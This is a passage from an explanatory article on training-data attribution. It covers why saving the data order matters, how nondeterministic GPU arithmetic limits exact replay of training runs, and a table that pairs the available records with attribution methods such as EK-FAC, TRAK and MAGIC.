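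The three-step run shows why the data order belongs on the list. Each of its six possible orders gives a different final value of θ, between 1.289 and 1.422. Someone who lost the order but kept the final weight could try all six and see which one ends at 1.422, but with 50,000 pictures there are far too many orders to try.

### When the same seed gives a different model

Saving the seeds and data order is not always enough to replay a training run exactly. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run, and because it rounds each result, the order can change the sum. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Such small differences can grow over thousands of steps until two runs produce noticeably different networks. A new software version or a different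 number of processors can have the same effect, so a developer who replaces the hardware may be unable to replay old runs.

Before a long run, developers can test whether training is reproducible by training twice for a few hundred steps and comparing the weights bit for bit. After the run, they can restart from one checkpoint and check whether training reproduces the next. In the dattri-LLM experiments, MAGIC's replay matched the original loss to within 0.00001, but over only 16 steps.

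If the replay drifts, closely spaced checkpoints limit the error, because each restart begins from the true weights. TracIn and SOURCE can still use the checkpoints without replay.

### Choosing a method

Choosing the question should come first, because extra records don't help if the method addresses a different one. Someone who has not yet trained the model can then decide what to save based on that question and the expected number of queries.

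| What you have | Question | Queries | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and the output's text | Where does this wording appear in the data? | Any number | Text search |
| Training data and final weights | Which examples does the network represent in a similar way? | Any number | Nearest neighbours in a hidden layer |
| Training data and final weights | How sensitive is the finished model to each example? | A few | EK-FAC, checked by short further training without the top-ranked examples |
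| Training data and final weights | How sensitive is the finished model to each example? | Hundreds or more | A gradient store, such as LoRIF's or TrackStar's |
| Training data, checkpoints and learning rates | What did each stage of training contribute? | A few | SOURCE |
| Everything needed for an exact replay | How would this model differ without an example? | Up to a few dozen | MAGIC |
| Gradients and optimizer state from every step | How would this model differ without an example? | Many | AdamW-influence, or data value embedding if only the gradients are available |
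| Training data, training code and the means for several runs | How would such models differ on average without an example? | Any number | TRAK or EK-FAC averaged over several models, checked by retraining |
| Training data but no weights | How would such models differ on average without an example? | Any number | TRAK on a proxy with a similar architecture |
| The model but no training data | What change to the input would change the answer? | Any number | A generated counterfactual example |
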